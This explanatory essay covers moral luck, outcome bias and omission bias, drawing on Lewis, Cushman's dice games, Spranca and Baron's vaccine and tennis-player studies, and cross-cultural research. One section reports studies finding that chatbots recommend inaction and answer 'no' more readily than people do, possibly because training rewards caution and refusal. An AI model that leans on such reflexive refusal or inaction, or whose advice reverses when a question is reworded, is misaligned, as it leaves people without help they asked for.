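Another argument for punishing successful attempts more severely is that success is evidence of a wholehearted attempt. Lewis agrees that someone who plans carefully and takes good aim should be punished more than someone who fires vaguely in the victim's direction. But success is poor evidence of wholeheartedness, and courts usually have better evidence. Even if older attackers were more wholehearted on average, and age were a better guide than success, few people would think it fair to give them longer sentences for their age.

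Lewis's own suggestion is that the present system is a lottery in disguise. He first imagines an open one, in which courts punish a risk with an equal risk. If the attacker gave his victim a 40% chance of dying, he draws from a bundle of four short straws and six long ones, and a short straw means execution. (Lewis says that any other maximum penalty would do.) He then changes the lottery step by step:

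1. An official draws the straw before the trial.
2. The official announces the result at once.
3. Winners get a short prison term, so that people still take the trial seriously.
4. An exact re-enactment of the crime, with a stand-in victim, replaces the straws.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the attacker loses.

Courts already use the last version. Lewis claims that none of the steps makes a significant difference to justice, so the present system is as just as drawing straws.

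It helps to put this in years. Suppose that an attacker gets 25 years if the victim dies and five if the victim lives. With a 40% chance of killing, the average sentence is:

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 years

Of 100 attackers who each took this risk with someone's life, about 40 will serve 25 years and 60 will serve five, a total of 1,300 years. A court could reach the same total by sentencing each of them to 13 years. If the chance of killing is 80%, the average rises to 21 years. More dangerous attackers therefore face a higher chance of the longer sentence, and no court has to work out the odds. On this view, Hal and Peter faced the same chance of the longer sentence, and Peter was unlucky.

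Lewis argues both sides of whether this is equal treatment. In its favour, all the attackers face the same odds, and they knew the rules when they committed the crime. Society also sends soldiers and firefighters into equal danger and doesn't think it has treated them unequally when only some die. On the other side, people who are equally guilty deserve to suffer equally, and a court that leaves their punishment to chance shares responsibility for the unequal result. Lewis thinks the defence has the better argument but that the other side is somehow right. Asked whether the practice is just, he answers, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

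Part of the answer may be that people mostly accept lotteries for burdens that are hard to divide. A court can't replace a 40% chance of execution with a partial execution, but it can replace a 40% chance of 25 years in prison and a 60% chance of five with a fixed 13-year sentence. The defence is therefore weaker for prison than for the death penalty, which is Lewis's main example.

In a footnote, Lewis also mentions a reversed lottery. If the victim's chance of dying were 50%, courts could give the long sentence to attackers whose victims lived. The odds would be the same, so if equal odds were all that justified the practice, the reversed version would be just as fair. Hardly anyone would accept it. Lewis would attribute this refusal to confusion, since he thinks people mistake bad luck in the draw for greater guilt. But the refusal suggests that people who want longer sentences for murderers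 want to punish the killing, and that the lottery doesn't describe their reasons.

### The trembling hand game

Because of luck, the person with the milder intention can even receive the heavier sentence. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes two brothers in Massachusetts who are both bad shots. Jon aims at a rival's heart and misses. Matt wants only to scare the rival by shooting over his shoulder, but hits him in the heart. According to the paper, Jon can expect five to ten years for attempted murder, and Matt a mandatory life sentence for second-degree murder.

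An experiment tested whether people do the same with real money. One player, the allocator, divides $10 with another, the responder, by choosing one of three dice to roll. The first die gives the allocator all $10 on a roll of 1 to 4, splits the money equally on a 5, and gives the responder all of it on a 6. The second die makes an equal split most likely, and the third makes it most likely that the responder gets everything. The choice of die shows what the allocator wants, but all three divisions are possible with any die.

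The responder can then add up to $9 to the allocator's money or take up to $9 away, at no personal cost. Each responder decided in advance what to do for each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out these decisions in only one game in ten, so that allocators would have little reason to choose a fair die just to avoid punishment.

Thirty pairs, recruited through Harvard, played this version. Eleven of the responders based their responses on the result alone, 14 on both the result and the die, and none on the die alone. The other five added $9 regardless of the die or the result. On average, responses were $4.29 lower after a selfish result than after an equal split, but only $1.47 lower for the selfish die than for the fair one. An allocator who chose the fair die and rolled a selfish result therefore did $2.82 worse than one who chose the selfish die and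 rolled an equal split.

Some of this was an attempt to even out the money. To estimate how much, Cushman and colleagues had another 30 pairs play with a single die that made all three results equally likely and left the allocator no choice. Responses were still $2.17 lower after a selfish result than after an equal one. The rest of the outcome effect appeared only when the allocator had some control.

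| Reason for the response | Selfish compared with equal | Generous compared with equal |
|---|---|---|
| Which die the allocator chose | −$1.47 | Not significant |
| Evening out the money | −$2.17 | +$2.53 |
| The result, when the allocator had some control | −$2.12 | Not significant |

The three effects in the middle column add up to $5.76. In a third set of pairs, allocators chose how to split the money without dice, and the difference was $5.77.

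Results mattered more here than in Cushman's stories, where intent usually counted for more than outcome. The responders had lost money themselves, and people who imagined being the victim in Li and colleagues' experiment also gave more weight to outcomes. Being the victim can't explain the whole effect, because responders who faced an allocator with no choice were victims too. Choosing the selfish die was also a fairly mild offence. Twenty-two of the 30 responders expected the allocator to choose it, and wanting to keep $10 is far less serious than wanting to kill someone. Once the part that evened out the money is removed, the effects of result and intention are close ($2.12 and $1.47), and the experiment doesn't show that either matters more.

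### Punishing a partner or leaving one

In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) compared punishing with walking away, using a simpler version of the game with 117 students at Brown University. The allocator had $4 and two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the allocator everything and a one-third chance of an equal split, and the fair die reversed those odds. In one condition, 31 responders could add or take away up to $2. In the other, 31 responders chose whether to play a second round with the same allocator or switch to a new one. Biologists and psychologists call the first response partner control and the second partner choice.

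| Response | Depended on the die chosen | Depended on the result | Depended on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or taking money | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 | 12 of 31 |
| Staying or switching | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

(Some responders used both the die and the result, so the rows add up to more than 31.)

People decided whether to stay mainly by the allocator's choice of die, but when they punished, they gave the die and the result equal weight. Each changed the average response by about 61 cents.

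The comparison between the two conditions is also less certain than it looks in the table. Nine of the 12 people who ignored both factors when they could add or take money gave the allocator the full $2 every time. When everyone who ignored both factors is excluded, results mattered significantly more for money than for staying, but the die mattered about equally. When they are included, the die mattered significantly more for staying, and the difference for results is no longer significant. Both differences were significant in the same analysis only when Martin and Cushman added the allocators' answers about what they would do as responders.

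Allocators also chose the fair die more often when responders could leave (14 of 27) than when responders could only add or take money (5 of 28). Martin and Cushman suggest that people may mind rejection more than a small and unlikely fine. The chance of a fine may also have made allocators think of the game as a matter of money, which weakened any wish to be fair for its own sake.

### Punishment as teaching

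Martin and Cushman explain the contrast by the purpose of each response. Someone deciding whether to keep a partner has to predict what the partner will do next, and the choice of die is the best guide. Someone who punishes can change what the partner does next, and an accident is a good opportunity to do so. A flatmate who leaves the stove on may not have noticed, so establishing that he meant no harm does little good, but if everyone is angry with him, he may check next time.

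Cushman and colleagues had offered much the same explanation for the first game. It explains why control matters, since there is no point in teaching somebody who can't affect the result. They add that punishing by results protects people against partners who lie about their intentions. Martin and Cushman suggest a further advantage of punishing by habit. A partner might refuse to learn in the hope that the punisher will give up, but this won't work on someone who punishes without calculating whether it is worthwhile.

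Fining drivers for crashes gives them a reason to take care even when nobody is watching how they drive. Suppose again that careless drivers crash on one journey in 1,000 and careful ones on one in 10,000, and that every crash brings a $10,000 fine. A careless journey then costs $10 in expected fines and a careful one $1, so taking care saves a driver an average of $9 per journey. The police could create the same incentive by fining carelessness directly, but only if they could see it.

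However, the experiments gave responders little reason to teach. The players were anonymous, and responders who punished would not meet the same allocator again. An allocator who chose the fair die had also done the best thing available and had nothing to learn. Martin and Cushman reply that people acquired the impulse to punish in lasting relationships, where it usually helps, and that they still act on it in the laboratory, where it doesn't help. This may be right, but an ordinary bias towards results would produce the same behaviour. Their pilot study also fits the theory poorly. Responders could punish and then had to play a second round with the same partner, so this was the only version in which they could have benefited from teaching a lesson. Almost none of them punished or rewarded, because they feared retaliation.

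Another account treats punishment as a message. In *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* (2021), Sarin and colleagues argue that people look for the meaning of a punishment and don't just react to how unpleasant it is. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* summarises evidence that people expect a punishment to work if it communicates a norm, even if it does the offender no harm. A longer sentence after a death might then express how seriously the community takes the loss of a life. But if a harmless punishment can send that message, a court could mark the death by convicting Dee of murder and Dum of attempted murder, and still send both to prison for the same length of time.

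Neither theory shows that unlucky people deserve more punishment. Fining a careful driver for an unavoidable crash may make them drive even more carefully, but the fine would still be unfair. At most, these theories explain why people feel that results should count, and that feeling can be useful even if it is mistaken.

They also fit carelessness much better than attempted murder. The flatmate needs to learn that he leaves the stove on, but Dum knew what he was doing. By the time a judge sentences him, a court has already found that he meant to kill. The result reveals no hidden carelessness, and Dum needs any lesson as much as Dee does.

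### When the effort is visible

If punishing by results is a way to deal with hidden conduct, people should have little reason to do it when they can see the conduct. Brownback and Kuhn tested this with 266 students. In each round, one player, the principal, could win $6 on the roll of a die. The principal began with one winning number, and another player, the agent, could buy up to four more. Each cost the agent 50 cents and raised the principal's expected winnings by a dollar.

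The principal always saw how many numbers the agent had bought, so learned nothing new about the agent from the roll. The principal could then pay 25 cents for every dollar taken from the agent, up to $4. Partners changed at random after each round.

Principals still punished bad luck. Each number the agent bought reduced the punishment by 36 cents, and a winning roll reduced it by 67 cents, almost as much as buying two numbers. By these estimates, an agent who bought two numbers would be punished by $1.27 if the principal lost, while an agent who bought none would be punished by $1.32 if the principal won.

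When other principals had to set the punishment before seeing the roll, each number bought reduced it by 57 cents instead of 36. This suggests that luck distracts people from effort, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and even less significant in a more conservative test.

Brownback and Kuhn also let some principals choose whether to see the roll before deciding. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost 25 cents. Agents seemed to understand better than principals how seeing the roll affected decisions. When agents could choose whether to reveal the roll, they revealed 85% of winning rolls but only 46% of losing ones.

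Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders did the same. Ninety-nine people recruited online, who had no money at stake, reduced their punishment by 20 cents for each number bought and by 28 cents for a win.

Brownback and Kuhn think luck distorts people's beliefs about the agent. They showed another 100 people a single round and offered a dollar for correctly guessing how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. The guesses were 0.16 higher after a win. This is a mistake, since people could see the purchase and the roll was pure chance.

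But this mistake is too small to explain much of the punishment. Each number an agent visibly bought raised the guess by 0.46. Among the other outsiders, it lowered the punishment by 20 cents. If luck affected punishment only through beliefs about the agent, a win should have lowered it by about 7 cents (0.16 ÷ 0.46 × 20), but it lowered it by 28. The rest must come from something else, perhaps a direct wish to punish bad results.

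Martin and Cushman could say that people are again misapplying a habit formed in situations where effort is hard to see. That would explain the behaviour, but they would be conceding that punishing bad luck is a mistake when effort is easy to see.

Punishment in the game also changed agents' later behaviour, as the teaching account predicts. Each dollar of punishment raised the next purchase by an average of 0.12 numbers among agents who had bought fewer than four, but lowered it by 0.19 among those who had already done their best by buying all four.

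Rewards for good results could teach the wrong lesson as well. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, set out a plan to test whether bonuses that depend on results can lead agents to choose a worse gamble over a better one. A pair of gambles on the same die shows how this could happen:

| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A pays | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 |
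| Gamble B pays | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $1 |

A is the better gamble, because the two offer the same prizes with the same chances, except that the lowest prize is $2 in A and $1 in B. Yet B pays more than A on every roll except a 6. If principals compare the two results and give a bonus whenever the agent's gamble paid more, agents who choose B will get the bonus five times out of six.

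## The vaccine and the tennis player: omission bias

In the experiments described so far, researchers varied what an agent had in mind or what happened afterwards. People also care how a harm came about. They are more lenient about harm caused by inaction than by action, a tendency called omission bias, which can lead them to accept a greater risk to avoid causing harm themselves. Some of the earliest studies of omission bias were about vaccines.

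Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept and still vaccinate their child. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 makes the child safer, so a parent who cares only about the child's survival should answer at least 9. Most people answered well below 9.

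Suppose a parent will accept a vaccine only if it kills at most 5 in 10,000 children, and the vaccine kills 7 in 10,000. The parent refuses, and the child's risk of dying stays at 10 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children all did this, 1,000 children would die instead of 700.

People were even more reluctant to vaccinate if the deaths came from a "risk group" and no test was available to identify the children in it. The overall death rate was the same, so parents had no reason to change their minds.

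Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that such studies show a general preference for inaction. Naming a tolerable death rate is complicated, and they thought it better to ask people simply whether they would vaccinate. Parents who refuse real vaccines may also believe that vaccinating is the more dangerous choice, in which case they are trying to reduce the risk. In a 1994 postal survey about the whooping cough vaccine, 43 of 103 respondents had not vaccinated their children or did not plan to, and these parents were more likely to hold that belief.

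*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used a simpler task. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In other versions the percentages were swapped. Forty-eight people rated both options from −100 to 100, imagining themselves as the physician, the patient and a public health official. Across all versions, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating. But they rarely chose the greater risk to avoid acting. They preferred doing nothing when it was riskier in 19 of 144 comparisons, and preferred treating when it was riskier in 3.

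### The tennis player's salad

Spranca and colleagues' best-known story is about John, a club tennis player who has to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. If Ivan eats it, a stomach ache will probably keep him awake and give John a chance. The story has three main endings:

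- John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen, and Ivan orders it.
- Ivan orders the house dressing himself, and John says nothing.
- Ivan orders Italian dressing, and John persuades him to switch.

In every ending, Ivan falls ill and John wins. Fifty-seven students at the University of Pennsylvania rated how immoral John was in each. Thirty-seven rated his silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one did the reverse. In a second story, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the driver who caused it. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and either way they fine the other driver, who is innocent. Thirty-nine students rated her silence as less bad, and none rated it as worse. Students who drew a distinction rated speaking and staying silent an average of 28 points apart on a 100-point scale.

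In all three endings, John wants and expects the same result, and he gets it when Ivan has a stomach ache and loses the match. Because John's intention and the outcome stay the same, a record of both would not explain why most students judged the endings differently. The students were responding to what caused the outcome, which was John's advice in two of the endings and Ivan's own order in the other.

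The students saw all the endings side by side, and Kneer and Machery found that this kind of comparison removed most of the effect of outcomes on blame. Spranca and colleagues also included endings in which the plan fails, because Ivan wins anyway or the police fine the right driver. Only nine of the 57 students judged John or Ellen more harshly for succeeding. So most people who compare the cases directly don't judge the agent by the result, but about two-thirds still judge action to be worse than silence.

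The students may not have thought the intention was the same in both cases. A man who lets his rival order the wrong dressing might not be willing to trick him into it. To rule this out, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Of 36 new participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still thought speaking was worse, and none thought staying silent was worse. For Ellen, the figure was five out of 33. The effect was therefore much weaker when the intention was plainly the same, although Spranca and colleagues had also changed the question and left out what happened next.

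Some of the students may also have been judging dishonesty, since John's recommendation deceives Ivan and Ellen's statement is a lie. Several mentioned lying. The medical choice involves no deception, so dishonesty can't explain the preference for inaction there.

### The replication

*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. Each participant read only one ending of each story. The table gives the differences between acting and staying silent as Cohen's d, where a positive number means a higher rating for acting.

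| Judgment | John | Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation the victim should receive | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Causality | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intention to harm | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Regret | −0.18 | −0.26 |

The omission bias is clearly present, with a close to medium effect size. It therefore doesn't depend on people seeing the endings together, contrary to what some critics had suspected.

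But the replication doesn't hold intention fixed, because people who read only one ending inferred a stronger intention when the agent acted. Spranca and colleagues had predicted this and showed people every ending to avoid it. Perceived intention probably explains only part of the effect. Its correlation with immorality was at most 0.27, so even Ellen's gap of 0.58 in perceived intention would account for a difference in immorality of roughly 0.16 (0.58 × 0.27), about a third of the total difference.

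The result for causality is hard to interpret because Jamison and colleagues asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan in the way that it did", which is a question about foresight.

Unexpectedly, participants thought the silent agents regretted their behaviour more. In earlier research, people expected more regret after a harmful action than after a harmful failure to act. Those studies mostly concerned innocent decisions that turned out badly, such as selling the wrong shares. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win, or that people assume a worse wrongdoer feels less remorse.

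### Causing harm and letting it happen

Of the 26 students who judged John's silence less harshly and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that he played a smaller part in causing the illness and that this justified their ratings. But people can invent such reasons afterwards, and condemnation can affect judgments of cause. Mark Alicke found that people consider a speeding driver more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present.

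Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, avoided this problem by also asking about trivial events that nobody would condemn. In one of their moral stories, Ed is driving five dying people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. In the matching omission, the climber is already slipping and could grab the cord if the driver slowed down, but the driver doesn't. In the trivial versions, the climber is a rock and the driver is late for the theatre. Twenty people judged the moral stories and another 20 the trivial ones, on seven-point scales.

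| Gap between action and omission | Moral stories | Trivial stories |
|---|---|---|
| How far the agent caused the outcome | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| How far the agent intended it | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| How impermissible the behaviour was | 0.84 | None |

People see an action as more of a cause than an omission even when the only result is that a rock falls, so moral disapproval can't be producing that difference. They also attribute more intention to actions than to omissions, but this difference is half as large in the trivial stories, which suggests that disapproval was increasing it in the others.

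If omission bias depends on perceived causation, it should disappear when an agent tries to cause harm and fails, since there is then no harm to have caused. Cushman and Young tested this online with 500 people. In one story, a burglar running from a policeman either knocks over a barrel or fails to stop it falling. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings of wrongness across all the stories averaged:

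| | Action | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| The agent means to do harm and succeeds | 5.68 | 5.51 |
| The agent does harm by accident | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| The agent means to do harm and fails | 4.86 | 5.15 |

The bias did disappear for failed attempts. But it was only 0.17 points for successful ones, so there was little to remove.

Cushman and Young's third experiment used the finding from the welding class that causation matters more to punishment than to wrongness. As they predicted, the gap between action and omission was larger for punishment (1.34 points) than for wrongness (0.97). They conclude that the distinction affects moral judgment mainly through causation. However, the gap for wrongness was nearly three-quarters of the gap for punishment, and the welding stories would suggest a bigger difference, so something besides causation probably makes actions seem more wrong than omissions.

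The way harm is caused can also affect moral judgments when both options are actions. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, asked people about an official who wants to deny a former alcoholic a liver transplant. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. The patient loses the liver either way, but 314 Americans tended to judge lowering his score as worse (d = 0.24). They also tended to judge it worse for a zookeeper to poison a parasite's hosts directly than to poison the parasite and kill the same number of species as a side effect (d = 0.36).

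A story that Spranca and colleagues gave to 27 participants shows what people may mean by causing something. A soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is standing in front of it and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 participants thought standing in the way was worse, and none thought leaving the antenna was worse. They seem to have asked whether the message would have got through if the soldier hadn't been there.

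By that test, John's silence did not cause Ivan's illness, because Ivan would have ordered the same dressing if John had stayed at home. Spranca and colleagues reply that John was there, knew about the allergy and could have prevented the illness with one sentence.

### Intent, norms and strategy

Omissions are also weaker evidence of intent. Acting usually takes some effort and a decision, while silence may come from shyness or inattention. This explains why readers who saw only one ending thought Ellen meant more harm when she lied than when she stayed silent.

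Stronger intention doesn't explain all of omission bias, as another of Spranca and colleagues' stories shows. A runaway train is heading down one track, and a mechanic can switch it to another. There are three workmen on one track and two on the other. If switching merely showed a stronger intention, people should think worse of a mechanic who switches the train towards three men, and correspondingly better of one who switches it towards two. Of the 32 people who gave usable rankings, 12 condemned the harmful switch without giving matching credit for the helpful one, and only one showed the opposite pattern.

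Social norms may explain the rest of the bias. Most people learn stricter rules against harming and lying than about helping and speaking up. Several students said that John had no responsibility to warn Ivan, and one said of Ellen that keeping your mouth shut "seems to be the norm". Similarly, very few American states punish people for failing to help someone in danger. Spranca and colleagues think people learn such rules because they usually work, then apply them to cases where the reasons for them don't apply.

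Peter DeScioli and colleagues proposed in *The omission strategy* (2011) that people choose omissions because others condemn them less. In their economic game, one player could take another's money by acting or by letting time run out, and players let time run out more often when a third person could punish them. This explains why people might prefer to do harm by omission, but not why others are more lenient about it. DeScioli and colleagues suggest that others are lenient because an omission leaves little evidence, which makes it risky to accuse anyone. People judged an agent as harshly as a killer when he pressed a button that did nothing except show that he had chosen not to rescue someone.

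That challenges Cushman and Young, because pressing a useless button causes no harm. But Spranca and colleagues found that only four of 27 people thought pocketing a stranger's change was worse in view of others than unseen. People may respond to evidence without regarding it as a moral reason.

### Is it a bias?

Spranca and colleagues call a way of thinking a bias if it prevents people from achieving their own goals, including their goals for others. They argue that the difference between acting and not acting has no moral importance in itself. They cite Jonathan Bennett, who held that the difference comes down to how many ways there are of producing a result. John has only a few ways to make Ivan ill by recommending the dressing, but he can fail to warn him while doing almost anything. Bennett couldn't see why that number should matter. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer agree, because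 they judge decisions by their expected consequences. Singer also thinks the distinction is convenient, since it lets people feel innocent while they ignore suffering they could easily prevent.

Many philosophers think people have a stricter duty not to harm others than to protect them from harm, a view known as the doctrine of doing and allowing. If the two duties were equally strict, someone who spends money on a holiday instead of saving a stranger's life would be as bad as a murderer, and nobody could pursue a life of their own until every preventable death had been prevented. The American Medical Association has in the past relied on the distinction between doing and allowing, when it accepted that doctors could withhold life-prolonging treatment from a dying patient but not give a lethal injection.

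Spranca and colleagues answer that such arguments depend on intuitions, which may themselves be biased, and that the examples often differ in other ways. For example, refusing to shoot one prisoner when a dictator threatens to shoot ten can be right because giving in would encourage the next dictator. But they also use selected examples. A pair of cases in which causing harm is no worse than allowing it doesn't prove that causing harm is never worse, because the distinction might matter only in some cases, such as when acting would violate the victim's rights.

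The word "bias" fits the vaccine case best. The same child faces both risks, so nobody is harmed for the sake of somebody else, and a parent who refuses the vaccine makes the child more likely to die. Even someone who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm has little reason to recommend refusing. The word is more debatable when a health official makes the decision, because the children whom the vaccine kills may not be the ones whom the flu would have killed.

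The word "bias" fits the tennis player case least well. Someone who thinks John's silence is less bad than his advice isn't working against any of their own goals. Calling that judgment a mistake assumes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it doesn't matter morally. Spranca and colleagues accept that people might judge better overall by sticking to the distinction, though they doubt it.

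### Language models that prefer not to act

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with people. The chatbots were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When breaking a moral rule would have had better consequences, the models usually recommended inaction, and more often than people did. A second study with 474 people found the same bias toward inaction, as did a third with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

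Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, so rewording the question reverses its advice.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes both biases. This might happen if trainers reward caution and refusal. But researchers who swapped fine-tuning data between models found that pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, was the main cause of a set of 32 cognitive biases, so fine-tuning may not be the source in every model.

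Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, suggest another possible reason for the inaction. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and 19 of the models usually kept to the rule. Most companies' newer models did so more strictly than their older ones. Rules such as "do not kill" mostly forbid actions, so a model that follows them will often recommend doing nothing even if it has no preference for inaction as such.

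Lee, Song and colleagues tried to isolate that preference with 218 pairs of dilemmas in *OMIT the Action* (2026). In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend will kill it unless someone intervenes, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model with a consistent view on whether the deer should be killed should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

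| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |

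Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones of the same family. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 still showed some, while Grok 4.3 leaned slightly towards action. Lee and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell from these figures whether the newer models still prefer inaction more than humans do. The percentages are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. The average rate for their eight main models was 30% on these dilemmas and about 12% on the ones they left out.

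A bigger problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair. A model that says no to everything would score 100% for omission bias without having any view about action, and Cheung and colleagues had already found that models favour the word. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, represents this kind of distortion with a formula:

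P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the model picks a given option. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. One can read θ as the model's underlying leaning, m as the push from the question's wording, and s as how strongly the leaning determines the answer. If θ and s are both 1 and m is 2, the model picks the option 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, although its leaning hasn't changed. To distinguish a bias against acting from a bias toward "no", researchers would need questions in which "no" sometimes means acting, like the second question about the roommate.

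Even a real preference for inaction isn't necessarily an error. Someone who sees a moral difference between doing and allowing might decline to have the deer killed and also decline to interfere with a friend who is about to kill it. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers who remove biases from a model have to make an ethical choice about which ones to keep.

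Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. Asking the eight main models to think step by step cut the average rate of double noes from 30% to 14%, but double yeses rose from 6% to 14%. Asking them to begin by stating a moral principle cut the average rate of double noes to 21%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 49% to 90%. The average rose to 40% when models had to argue against their first answer, and to 57% when they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed.

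## The same harm in ten societies, and the same harm from a machine

Most of the people who judged Jenny, Anna and John lived in the United States or Europe, and people elsewhere may weigh intention differently. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports how 322 people in ten societies on six continents judged stories about wrongdoing. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

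Each person heard four stories, in which someone hits a stranger, takes another person's bag, poisons a village well or eats a forbidden food. Some characters acted deliberately. Others made a mistake, such as picking up a bag that looked like their own or putting insecticide in the water because they believed it was safe. In the remaining versions, Barrett and colleagues left out the intention and gave the character a motive for or against the act. People rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation. The three ratings were closely correlated, so Barrett and colleagues analysed them as one.

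The odds of a harsher verdict were five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The last column of the table converts such odds ratios into percentages, assuming that half of the judges would call the accidental version "bad" or worse.

| Violation | Odds of a harsher verdict multiplied by | Share who would call the deliberate version "bad" or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Eating forbidden food | 1.5 (not quite significant) | 60% |
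| Poisoning a well | 7 | 88% |
| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| All four together | 5 | 83% |

Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect on Yasawa or among the Himba, and the Hadza gave it little or no weight when judging theft and poisoning. Intention made less difference for food taboos nearly everywhere, and its effect varied most between societies for theft.

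Barrett and colleagues also asked about excuses for hitting someone. Every society accepted self-defence, as well as hitting a man who was blocking the way to a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes counted as strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not on Yasawa. One difference between these excuses is that bystanders can see an attacker or a fire, but they have to take someone's word that he made a mistake.

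### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, doubted that the Yasawans' answers meant much. They had given all the acts the same mild rating, and Sperber thought they might have considered it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also set among strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some or all of the variation.

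McNamara, Willard and colleagues went back to Yasawa with a larger sample and added failed attempts in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (2019). Yasawans hold that nobody can really know another person's thoughts, and they discourage talk about them. Anthropologists call these opacity of mind norms. The researchers compared 151 Yasawans with 561 Canadians and Americans and with 219 Indo-Fijians, the descendants of Indian labourers. Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians depend heavily on their families, but they don't have these norms. The table shows how accidents compared with failed attempts on a five-point scale.

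| Judgment | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the act was | Accident worse by 0.20 | Attempt worse by 0.85 | Attempt worse by 0.50 |
| How much punishment it deserved | Accident worse by 0.15 (borderline) | Attempt worse by 0.55 | Attempt worse by 0.46 |

These Yasawans rated accidents 0.81 points worse than harmless acts, and deliberate harm another 0.29 points worse than accidents, so they were not just pointing to the middle of the scale. They considered intention, but gave it less weight than the outcome. The Indo-Fijians' answers make it unlikely that close family ties alone explain this.

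Yasawans also doubted that the accidents were accidents. When asked whether the person had acted on purpose, they answered more than a point closer to "on purpose" than the other groups did. Some of their harshness may therefore come from suspicion. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe a similar suspicion among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, who remind one another in legal disputes that people can lie about their reasons.

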